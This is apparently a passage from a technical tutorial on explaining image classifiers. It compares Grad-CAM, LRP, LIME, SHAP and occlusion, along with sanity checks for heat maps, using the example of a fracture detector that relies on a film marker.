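If two feature maps have weights 2 and −1, a cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell where their values are 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which becomes 0. Finally, the developer stretches the grid to the size of the film and lays it on top.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. When this grid is stretched over a film of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers about 143 by 143 pixels. On a film 40 centimetres wide, each cell is a square nearly 3 centimetres across. A letter 1 centimetre high and wide fills about an eighth of a cell, and a hairline fracture fills even less. The stretching also blends neighbouring cells into a soft blob with no visible grid, and a viewer may mistake the blob's centre for a precise location.

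A blob in the corner is still useful, since nothing there should affect the score. But if a marker lies close to the bone, the map can't show whether the marker or the bone raised the score. A blob over a fracture is also ambiguous, because the network might be using the crack, the shape of the bone or the swelling around it. Cropping the film helps, because each cell then covers less anatomy. Cropping is probably why the maps for the Adelaide hip model could separate the inner edge of the femoral neck from the outer one.

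The Decoder's *Clinical AI* describes a test of seven heat-map methods on ten conditions in chest X-rays. All seven methods located disease less accurately than radiologists did. The researchers suspected that stretching the maps from 14 by 14 to about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels partly caused the errors. The networks may also have been using evidence outside the diseased area, in which case a map that accurately showed this evidence would still miss the disease.

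Two other steps in the recipe lose information. Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the class, so a marker that *lowers* the fracture score leaves no colour. If the network has a separate score for "no fracture", the developer can make a second map for that. Averaging the slopes can also cancel them out. If a feature map has a slope of 1 in its left half and −1 in its right half, its weight is 0 and it drops out, even though it affects the score everywhere. HiResCAM, a variant covered in the breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), avoids this cancellation by multiplying each cell by its own slope, but the grid is as coarse as before.

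### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide the score itself among the pixels instead of asking how it would change. Their method, usually called LRP, treats the score as the output's "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The total must stay the same at every layer, a requirement they compare to a conservation law.

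Many ways of dividing the score would satisfy that requirement. The basic rule splits each unit's relevance in proportion to what its inputs fed into it. If unit *i* has the value *a*ᵢ and a connection of strength *w*ᵢₖ to unit *k*, then

*R*ᵢ = Σₖ *R*ₖ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ / Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ

where the lower sum runs over all the inputs to *k*. On the film with both a break and a marker, the simple fracture model has a score of 5 and its inputs contribute 4 and 3. The rule gives the break 4/7 of the score, about 2.9, and the marker about 2.1.

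The rule can produce very large relevances when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1 and its inputs contribute 5 and −4.9. Their sum is 0.1, so the rule assigns them relevances of 50 and −49. A common remedy, the epsilon rule, adds a small number to the denominator. Adding 0.1 reduces the relevances to 25 and −24.5, but these sum to only 0.5, so half of the unit's relevance is lost. Another version, the gamma rule, favours positive contributions. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) criticises the need for developers to tune these settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset.

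The basic rule also fails on the saturation example. At (1, 1) the unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) has a value of 0, so it gets no relevance and passes none back to the break or the marker. This is expected because, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, the original LRP rules equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from adjustments for numerical stability. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) finds the same resemblance in a ReLU network with the epsilon rule, and notes that LRP therefore has an implicit baseline of zero. LRP too gives no credit to pixels with a value of zero, which may be mid-grey if the developer subtracted the average brightness first.

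Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT to avoid this. It passes back each unit's change from its value on a baseline image, and gives the break and the marker 0.5 each in a single backward pass. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) applied it to fracture X-rays, with an all-zero image as the baseline. They assumed that the network's score for this baseline was 0. Developers should check that assumption, because a network can easily give an empty image a non-zero score.

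The attributions that LRP and DeepLIFT produce depend on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give identical outputs for every input, and showed that both methods attribute those outputs differently in each network. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as unaffected by wiring under its standard rules, but the counterexample is hard to dismiss, at least for the version of LRP it used. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this weakness because they depend only on the function from input to output.

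### Choosing a method

All of these methods require access to the network itself. A hospital that bought a fracture detector and sees only its scores can't use any of them, and has to hide or replace parts of the film instead. For a developer with full access, the main differences are these:

| Method | What it needs | Finest detail | Backward passes per film | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
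| Plain gradient | Slopes at the pixels | One pixel | 1 | Speckle, saturation |
| SmoothGrad | Slopes at the pixels | One pixel | About 50 | Saturation |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes at the pixels, a baseline | One pixel | 20 to 300 | Features that match the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Values and slopes at an inner layer | One grid cell | 1 (partial) | Small objects |
| LRP | A rule for every type of layer | One pixel | 1 | Cancelling inputs, unsupported layers |

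Computing time only matters for large collections. Three hundred passes are manageable for one puzzling film, but 10,000 films would need 3 million. A sensible approach is to run Grad-CAM on the whole collection to see which regions it highlights, then use integrated gradients, with more than one baseline, on the films that look wrong. *No Masks Needed* (2025) describes a medical-imaging team that abandoned Grad-CAM for integrated gradients after preliminary experiments, because Grad-CAM's maps were too coarse for fine structures.

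Many current image models are *vision transformers*, which cut the picture into square patches and let every patch exchange information with the others through a mechanism called attention. Developers can still use Grad-CAM on these models by arranging the patches' internal values back into a grid, but this doesn't make the map any finer, since a common design has 196 patches, which again form a 14-by-14 grid.

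*Attention rollout*, a method specific to transformers, multiplies together the layers' attention weights to estimate how much information from each patch reached the output. It doesn't use the class score, so it produces the same map for "fracture" and "no fracture". *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) scored maps by removing patches in order of importance. On a standard set of photographs, rollout scored 0.27, LRP scored 0.34, and two methods that combine attention or activations with gradients, one of them the paper's own, scored 0.37 to 0.38.

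LRP needs new rules for attention, which a version called AttnLRP supplies. But *HiLRP* (2026) reports that existing versions conserve relevance only in the plain design, where every patch attends to every other. In other designs, they either stop at a layer they have no rule for or lose relevance without warning. A developer can detect this loss by adding up the pixel relevances and comparing the total with the score.

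A method's record on convolutional networks is a poor guide to its behaviour on transformers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks of both types and found that the rankings didn't carry over. On convolutional networks and most transformers, Grad-CAM and its relatives were best at placing their colour inside a box drawn around the object. When the researchers replaced the boxes with exact outlines, they found that most of this advantage came from the boxes being too easy to hit. Attention rollout and AttnLRP worked on only one of the seven transformer variants. Plain gradients and integrated gradients ran on all of them, but in designs that restrict attention to small windows, the edges of the windows can leave artefacts in the map. A straight edge in such a map may therefore come from the network's design rather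 than anything on the film.

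## Measuring contributions by hiding or replacing features

A hospital that can't inspect how its fracture detector works can still alter a film, resubmit it and compare the scores. If covering the printed marker lowers the score, the marker was probably contributing to it. Methods based on this idea work with any model because they use only its outputs. But covering the marker means replacing it with something else, and a poor replacement can make the explanation misleading.

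### Covering one area at a time

The simplest of these methods is *occlusion*. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct class, then moved the square and repeated the measurement. Plotting the probability for each position of the square gives a heat map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) lists a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

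In another of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest feature map in a late layer responded to lettering on a car, but covering a wheel affected the classification more than covering the lettering did. Measuring the output helps because a network can detect lettering without relying on it much.

Occlusion is slow on large images. Moving a square of 100 by 100 pixels across a film of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels in steps of 50 takes 1,521 queries. The size of the square also matters, since a small one may leave enough of a marker for the model to recognise, and a large one may cover both the marker and the bone.

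### Switching off random patches

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many areas at once. To explain one prediction for an image, the developer:

1. divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called *superpixels*;
2. makes many copies of the image and switches off a random selection of patches in each, by filling them with a plain colour;
3. runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the class she wants to explain;
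4. gives each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original;
5. fits a small linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are on.

The weights of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

where *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are on in that copy. The first term is small when *g* matches *f* on copies close to the original. Closeness is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The second term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of patches in the explanation, to ten in their image examples.

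For text, the developer removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. One explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

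LIME can only find cues that the developer can hide. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of image patches can explain that label. The inverted colours of Mount Sinai's emergency films would be just as hard to find with LIME.

### The husky and the wolf

To see whether explanations help people notice a shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a linear classifier on features from an early layer of Inception, Google's image network. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

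The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies and wolves apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

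| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but this was an easy test. The classifier had one dominant cue, the snow, which was easy to see and name, and both mistakes pointed to it. Nearly half of the students had named it before they saw any explanation. Nobody looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Noticing the cue also didn't always change a student's mind. Three students still trusted the classifier at the end, and only two hadn't named the snow, so at least one student named it and trusted the classifier anyway.

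### Dividing the credit when features interact

Suppose the fracture model gives less weight to the marker when it also finds a break:

score = −2 + 4*B* + 3*M* − 2*BM*

A film with both features now scores 3 instead of 5. The other scores stay the same: 2 for only a break, 1 for only a marker and −2 for neither. The film with both is therefore 5 points above the baseline, and an explanation should divide those 5 points between the break and the marker.

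Removing one feature at a time doesn't do this. Removing the break lowers the score from 3 to 1, and removing the marker lowers it from 3 to 2. These drops total only 3 of the 5 points, because each feature partly makes up for the loss of the other. Adding each feature alone to an empty film raises the score by 4 for the break and 3 for the marker, which totals 2 points too many.

The *Shapley value* averages over the possible orders of adding the features:

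| Order | Break adds | Marker adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break first | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Marker first | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Integrated gradients, with the empty film as the baseline, also gives 3 and 2 here, though the two methods can disagree on other models.

Lloyd Shapley devised the value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the payout. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

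φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty set. Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, as in the table, the fraction is always 1/2.

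Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy together. *Efficiency*, also called completeness, means that the contributions add up to the whole change in output. *Symmetry* means that two features get equal credit if they add the same amount to every combination of the other features. The *dummy* condition means that a feature that never adds anything gets zero credit. *Linearity* means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two models.

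In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into wide use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all explain an output as a constant plus one contribution per feature. They proved that Shapley values are the only explanations of this form with three properties, including *consistency*. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its credit must not fall. Developers combine SHAP values over a whole dataset to get a global explanation.

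### Estimating Shapley values

The formula requires the output for every combination of features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and the 79 in Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model have about 6 × 10²³. A method called TreeSHAP can exploit the structure of decision trees to avoid this enumeration. For other models, developers usually sample. They can draw random orders and average what each feature adds, or use *Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee built from LIME's regression. Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's closeness weights with

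(*n* − 1) / [ *C*(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ]

for a combination in which *s* of the *n* features are present, where *C*(*n*, *s*) is the number of combinations of that size. The fitted model must also match the original exactly when all the features are present and when none are. If the developer could query every combination, this regression would return the exact Shapley values.

LIME's own weights usually give a different answer. If LIME weights the four fracture scores equally, it gives the break 3 and the marker 2. If the weights fall so steeply that the empty film hardly counts, it gives 2 and 1, the same as removing one feature at a time. Other widths give values in between, so the explanation depends on the width σ that the developer chooses. Amoukou and Brunel note that σ is particularly hard to choose when there are many features.

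The two methods also make different comparisons. In Aas and colleagues' example of a driver's risk of crashing, Shapley values explain how her risk differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average for similar drivers.

Many estimators now query combinations in opposite pairs, such as the break without the marker and the marker without the break. On the fracture model, those two films differ by 1 point, and the full and empty films differ by 5. The contributions must therefore differ by 1 and add up to 5, so they are 3 and 2. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps in general. Any *v* is the sum of a part that has the same value for a combination and its opposite, and a part that changes only in sign between them. Pairing separates out the first part, which has no effect on the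 Shapley values.

The OddSHAP estimator fits only the part that changes sign. On a health dataset with 79 features, after 5,864 queries, its mean squared error was about a sixtieth of the error from sampling random orders. It had the best average rank across eight datasets, although another estimator beat it on some of them.

### Hidden patches create strange images

These methods assume that hiding a patch removes information without adding any, but a network may respond to whatever covers the patch. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ordinary photographs and gave them to a standard convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with what was still visible. When the team ran LIME with eight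 different fill colours, the patches it ranked highest agreed across colours hardly more than random explanations would.

The same thing happens with medical images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labelled "tumour". When they masked irrelevant patches, the answer changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still in view. LIME could take this as a sign that the irrelevant patches were evidence of a tumour. (A dishonest developer can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs to hide what a model relies on.)

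Filling each patch with its own average colour looks less strange, but it may not hide much. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, re-examined the husky photograph using a version of Inception rather than the deliberately bad classifier. The model gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% for the unaltered photograph. When every patch but one was filled with its average colour, the probability was still 77%, partly because the edges between the filled patches preserved the outlines in the picture. When those patches were filled with black, it was 9%, and "Siberian husky" came first with 59%. Changing the fill to black also swapped the order of LIME's two most important patches.

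Sokol and Flach noticed that the snow still looked like snow after averaging, and concluded that its importance in the original experiment is doubtful. This conclusion seems too strong. The 60 extra photographs are separate evidence that the bad classifier used snow, and a fill that leaves the snow in place should make LIME's estimate of its importance too low.

Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution, because the developer can leave out patches of the image instead of filling them in. When Jain and colleagues did this, the network's answers stayed relevant to what remained. For convolutional networks, they reduced the problem by retraining with half the patches removed at random. But retraining produces a new network, and its explanations may not apply to the one already in use.

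Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, corrects the network's outputs without changing the network. It multiplies the class scores by a matrix and adds a constant to each, choosing these numbers so that the predictions for masked images match those for the originals as closely as possible. A model with two classes needs only six numbers. In their medical tests, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. But it can't recover evidence that the network failed to detect, because any two masked images with the same scores get the same correction.

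### Replacing a feature from all cases or from similar ones

A developer can hide a feature in one patient's record by substituting values from other patients in the data. *Marginal* replacement draws those values from all patients, while *conditional* replacement draws them only from patients who match this one on the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two give the same result only when the features are independent.

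Suppose again that the emergency department marks all its films, that no other department uses markers, and that half of the films come from the emergency department. The fracture model, without the interaction, now receives the department as an extra input but does not use it. A marker adds 3 to the score, and the average film gets 1.5 from markers, so a marked film gets 1.5 more than average from its marker. Marginal replacement attributes all 1.5 to the marker. With conditional replacement, knowing the department is enough to know that there is a marker, so the department adds 1.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, the marker and the department each get 0.75, even though the model does not use the department.

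*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example of this kind and argues that conditional replacement is the wrong way to explain a model. Shapley's dummy condition doesn't prevent the error because it applies to *v*, and conditional replacement makes *v* depend on the department even though the model doesn't.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which amounts to marginal replacement. Janzing and colleagues thought SHAP should have been defined with marginal replacement in the first place. Aas and colleagues favored the conditional definition. They warned that the approximation could give very wrong explanations even for a linear model, and developed better estimates of the conditional values.

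A serious weakness of marginal replacement is that it tests the model on impossible cases, such as a marked film from a department that never uses markers. The model has seen no such film in training, so its output may be arbitrary, as with a photograph full of black squares.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and simulated applicants who set the features that an explanation ranked highest to their average values. Following the marginal rankings reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ones, which can credit features that the model barely uses. In a second experiment, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes.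 The conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and conditional replacement spread the credit to the others.

A developer looking for shortcuts wants to know what the model uses, so marginal replacement is usually the better choice. Conditional replacement could credit a marker just because it tends to accompany a break, even if the model doesn't use markers. But it can reveal that a model's inputs stand in for something it never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional replacement credited body mass index, which wasn't an input. They acknowledge that a developer could also find such stand-ins by checking correlations directly.

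Correlated features can share credit under marginal replacement too. If the fracture model added 1.5 for a marker and 1.5 for the emergency department, it would give every real film the same score as before, but the marker would seem only half as important. Aas and colleagues suggest grouping features that depend on each other and reporting one contribution for each group.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of replacement, which developers can use if they know how the features affect one another. It draws values for the hidden features from the distribution they would have if someone had set the other features by hand. If two features are related only because they have a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result is the same as with marginal replacement. If one feature causes the other, the results can differ.

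Software packages differ in how they replace features. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal replacement by default, while the shapr package offers several conditional estimates. Two teams could therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same patient and model without either making a mistake. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to state such choices whenever they publish an attribution, and provide a ten-item checklist for doing so.

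### Results that change from run to run

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so running it twice on one film can produce two different rankings. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but Sokol and Flach say this gives only an illusion of stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the instability by running LIME several times on the same image and patches and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. A developer who finds poor agreement can use more copies. *S-LIME* (2021) automates this by using a statistical test to decide how many copies a stable explanation needs.

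More realistic fills don't necessarily make LIME more stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME with two versions that fill the hidden patches with generated, realistic content. Each method was run ten times on each of 100 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings averaged 0.889 for ordinary LIME and 0.852 and 0.723 for the other two. But ordinary LIME can be consistently wrong if the network reacts to the plain patches in the same way every time. Repeating the runs with a different fill colour can expose that error.

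## Testing whether a heat map reflects the model

A method can give the same heat map on every run and still be wrong, and a wrong map can look as sensible as a right one. Before relying on a map, a developer can run four checks: randomise the network's weights, retrain the network, delete the pixels that the map highlights, and plant a cue to see whether the map highlights it.

### Randomising the weights

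The developer computes a map for a film, replaces the network's weights (its learned parameters) with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same film and class. If the two maps look alike, they probably depend on the film and not on anything the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check and showed that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. They randomised networks one layer after another, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from *guided backpropagation* and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, and Guided Grad-CAM combines this method with Grad-CAM.

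Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from the baseline, so the image's shapes appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

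Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only guess on new images, but guided backpropagation highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

### The dispute over randomisation

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the test images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and a faithful method would then give similar maps for both. They built tasks whose images contained more than one object. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as plain gradients did, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network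 and both photographs for the random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. Researchers often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a near-perfect result because its two maps would be unrelated. Speckled gradient maps benefit in the same way.

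The other problem is that randomising the layers nearest the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If the earlier layers barely respond to a lake's smooth surface, a faithful map should leave the lake blank whatever the later layers do. Binder and colleagues tested maps another way, by hiding parts of images and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients, despite doing worse on the randomisation check.

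The check is therefore useful for rejecting methods but not for ranking them. If an image contains several possible cues and its heat map hardly changes when every weight is randomised, the developer shouldn't use the map to debug that network. She learns little from a map that does change. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity of its maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they highlight what the model uses, but maps of random dots would also have low similarity.

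### Training the network again

The second check is to train the same kind of network on the same data from a different random seed, and compare the two networks' maps. (Rerunning LIME with a new seed on one network tests only the randomness in LIME.)

If the two networks' maps differ, the method may be noisy, or one network may rely on the marker and the other on the bone, in which case faithful maps should differ. Either way, the developer can't assume that her conclusions about one network will hold for its retrained replacement. Matching maps are ambiguous too, since an edge detector would produce the same map for both networks.

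Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, combined the first two checks with a test of location. They used 10,675 chest films labelled for a collapsed lung and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, and set four criteria:

- The map had to locate the disease better than an average of the outlines or boxes on other patients' films, which ignores the film in question.
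- With random weights, the map had to differ from the original by at least as much as the maps of two different films do.
- After retraining, the two maps had to have an SSIM above 0.5.
- The same had to hold between two different network designs.

The table lists the datasets on which each method met these minimum standards.

| Method | Location | Random weights | Retraining | Other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
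| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
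| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

No method met all four criteria. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but highlights whole regions of the image. It located disease best and gave the most repeatable maps, with an SSIM of 0.84 between maps from two pneumonia networks. But its maps did not change enough when the networks' weights were randomised, so some of that repeatability may come from shapes in the image. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation check on both datasets, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's point that the result of the check depends on the task.

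### Deleting the highlighted pixels

For the third check, the developer deletes pixels in the order of the map's ranking, replacing them with a neutral value, and records the model's probability after each step. The average fall over *K* steps is called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1/*K*) × Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₖ)]

where *x*ₖ is the film after *k* steps. A good map should produce a larger fall than deleting the same number of pixels at random.

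The simple fracture model gives a film with both a break and a marker a probability of 0.99. If a map correctly ranks the break first, deleting the two features in turn lowers the probability to 0.73 and then 0.12, an average fall of 0.57 from the original 0.99. If a map ranks the marker first, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the average fall is 0.49. The difference is small because both orders end with the same two features deleted.

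A large fall in the score means that the model relied on those pixels or that it reacted to their replacement, as Jain and colleagues' network reacted to black squares. Repeating the test with a different fill helps show which happened. A small fall doesn't prove that the map is wrong, because the model may have a second cue that is enough by itself, as in the saturation example. An *insertion* test can reveal this by starting from a blurred film and restoring the highlighted pixels first. If they contain a cue that is enough by itself, the score rises immediately.

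The developer can also alter an X-ray until the model does worse, and check whether the heat map changes too. Zhang, Chao and colleagues did this with chest X-rays in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. Their alterations were so subtle that experts identified the altered X-rays less than 44.8% of the time. The AUC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% while its heat maps stayed the same, so a doctor could not have detected the drop from the maps.

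### Planting a cue

Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for a real film. A developer can get around this by adding a small marker to most of the positive training films and few of the negative ones, then training a network on them. She first confirms that the network uses the marker by adding it to new films and removing it again. Then she measures how much of the map's colour falls on the marker. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial on chest films, includes such an exercise.

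If the marker covers 1% of the film and gets 1% of the colour, the map has failed to show it, and a map from the same method that shows no shortcuts is no evidence that the hospital's real network is free of them. If the marker gets 40%, the developer should also compute the map for a network trained without the planted marker, because a bright letter may get colour in any map that multiplies slopes by pixel values, whether or not the network relies on it.

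Passing shows that the method can detect when this kind of network relies on a small, bright object, but the method may still miss reliance on a difference in sharpness across the whole film. In Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, too, the network could reach high accuracy only by using the object they had chosen.

### Matching the expert and matching the model

None of the four checks requires a radiologist, because they test whether a map matches the model, not whether it matches an expert's judgment. Patient B's film has a marker but no break, and a faithful map puts all the colour on the marker. A radiologist would call that map wrong, although it accurately describes a bad model. A map with its colour on the bone would look more reasonable but would hide the model's reliance on the marker.

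Arun and colleagues' location test measures how well a heat map agrees with the expert. On the films of collapsed lungs, where a perfect score is 1, XRAI scored 0.224, the average outline scored 0.142, and a network trained to outline collapsed lungs scored 0.404. Training a network to draw outlines is therefore a better way to get them. But the low scores don't prove that the maps misrepresented the classifier. The team note that a classifier might be detecting the chest tube, much of which lies outside the outline.

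The test of seven methods on chest X-rays that The Decoder described has the same ambiguity, and the researchers acknowledged that it is difficult to tell whether the map or the model is at fault when a map highlights the wrong area. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM, generally the best method, overlapped with the reference 24% less than the second set did, averaged over ten conditions, and did worst on small or irregular shapes. The network detected medical devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map landed on a device only about 36% of the time.

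*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports an even poorer match on three-dimensional scans. A radiologist judged 150 maps from a conventional network and found that 37 highlighted the correct slice and none highlighted the core of the lesion.

Few studies measure both kinds of agreement. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) measures both for networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. The deletion scores below are averages over three networks. The overlap scores are for the most accurate network. Each is the area that the map and the pathologists' outline share, divided by the area that either covers.

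| Method | Fall in probability on deletion | Overlap with pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| LIME, average of three segmentations | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.38 |

SHAP ranked first on agreement with the model and third on agreement with the pathologists. The other methods were in the same order in both rankings. SHAP scored lower than Grad-CAM++ on overlap, but the difference was not statistically significant.

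da Silva also found that more accurate networks had maps that overlapped more with the outlines (a correlation of 0.81), and argues that the networks were therefore probably using real signs of cancer. This is weak evidence, because the 15 data points come from only three networks. The overlap scores also include only images that the networks correctly classified as cancer, and so leave out the false alarms, where a shortcut might be easiest to see.

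### When methods disagree

da Silva suggests that pathologists could have more confidence in regions that at least two of the three most similar methods highlight. This is reasonable as a first filter, but two methods can share a weakness, such as giving no credit to black pixels. Methods also often disagree.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ordered the features differently or gave them opposite signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match.

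The team then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On a dataset about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. On patient A's film, which has no marker, the plain gradient for the marker is still 3 and gradient times input is 0, and both values are correct.

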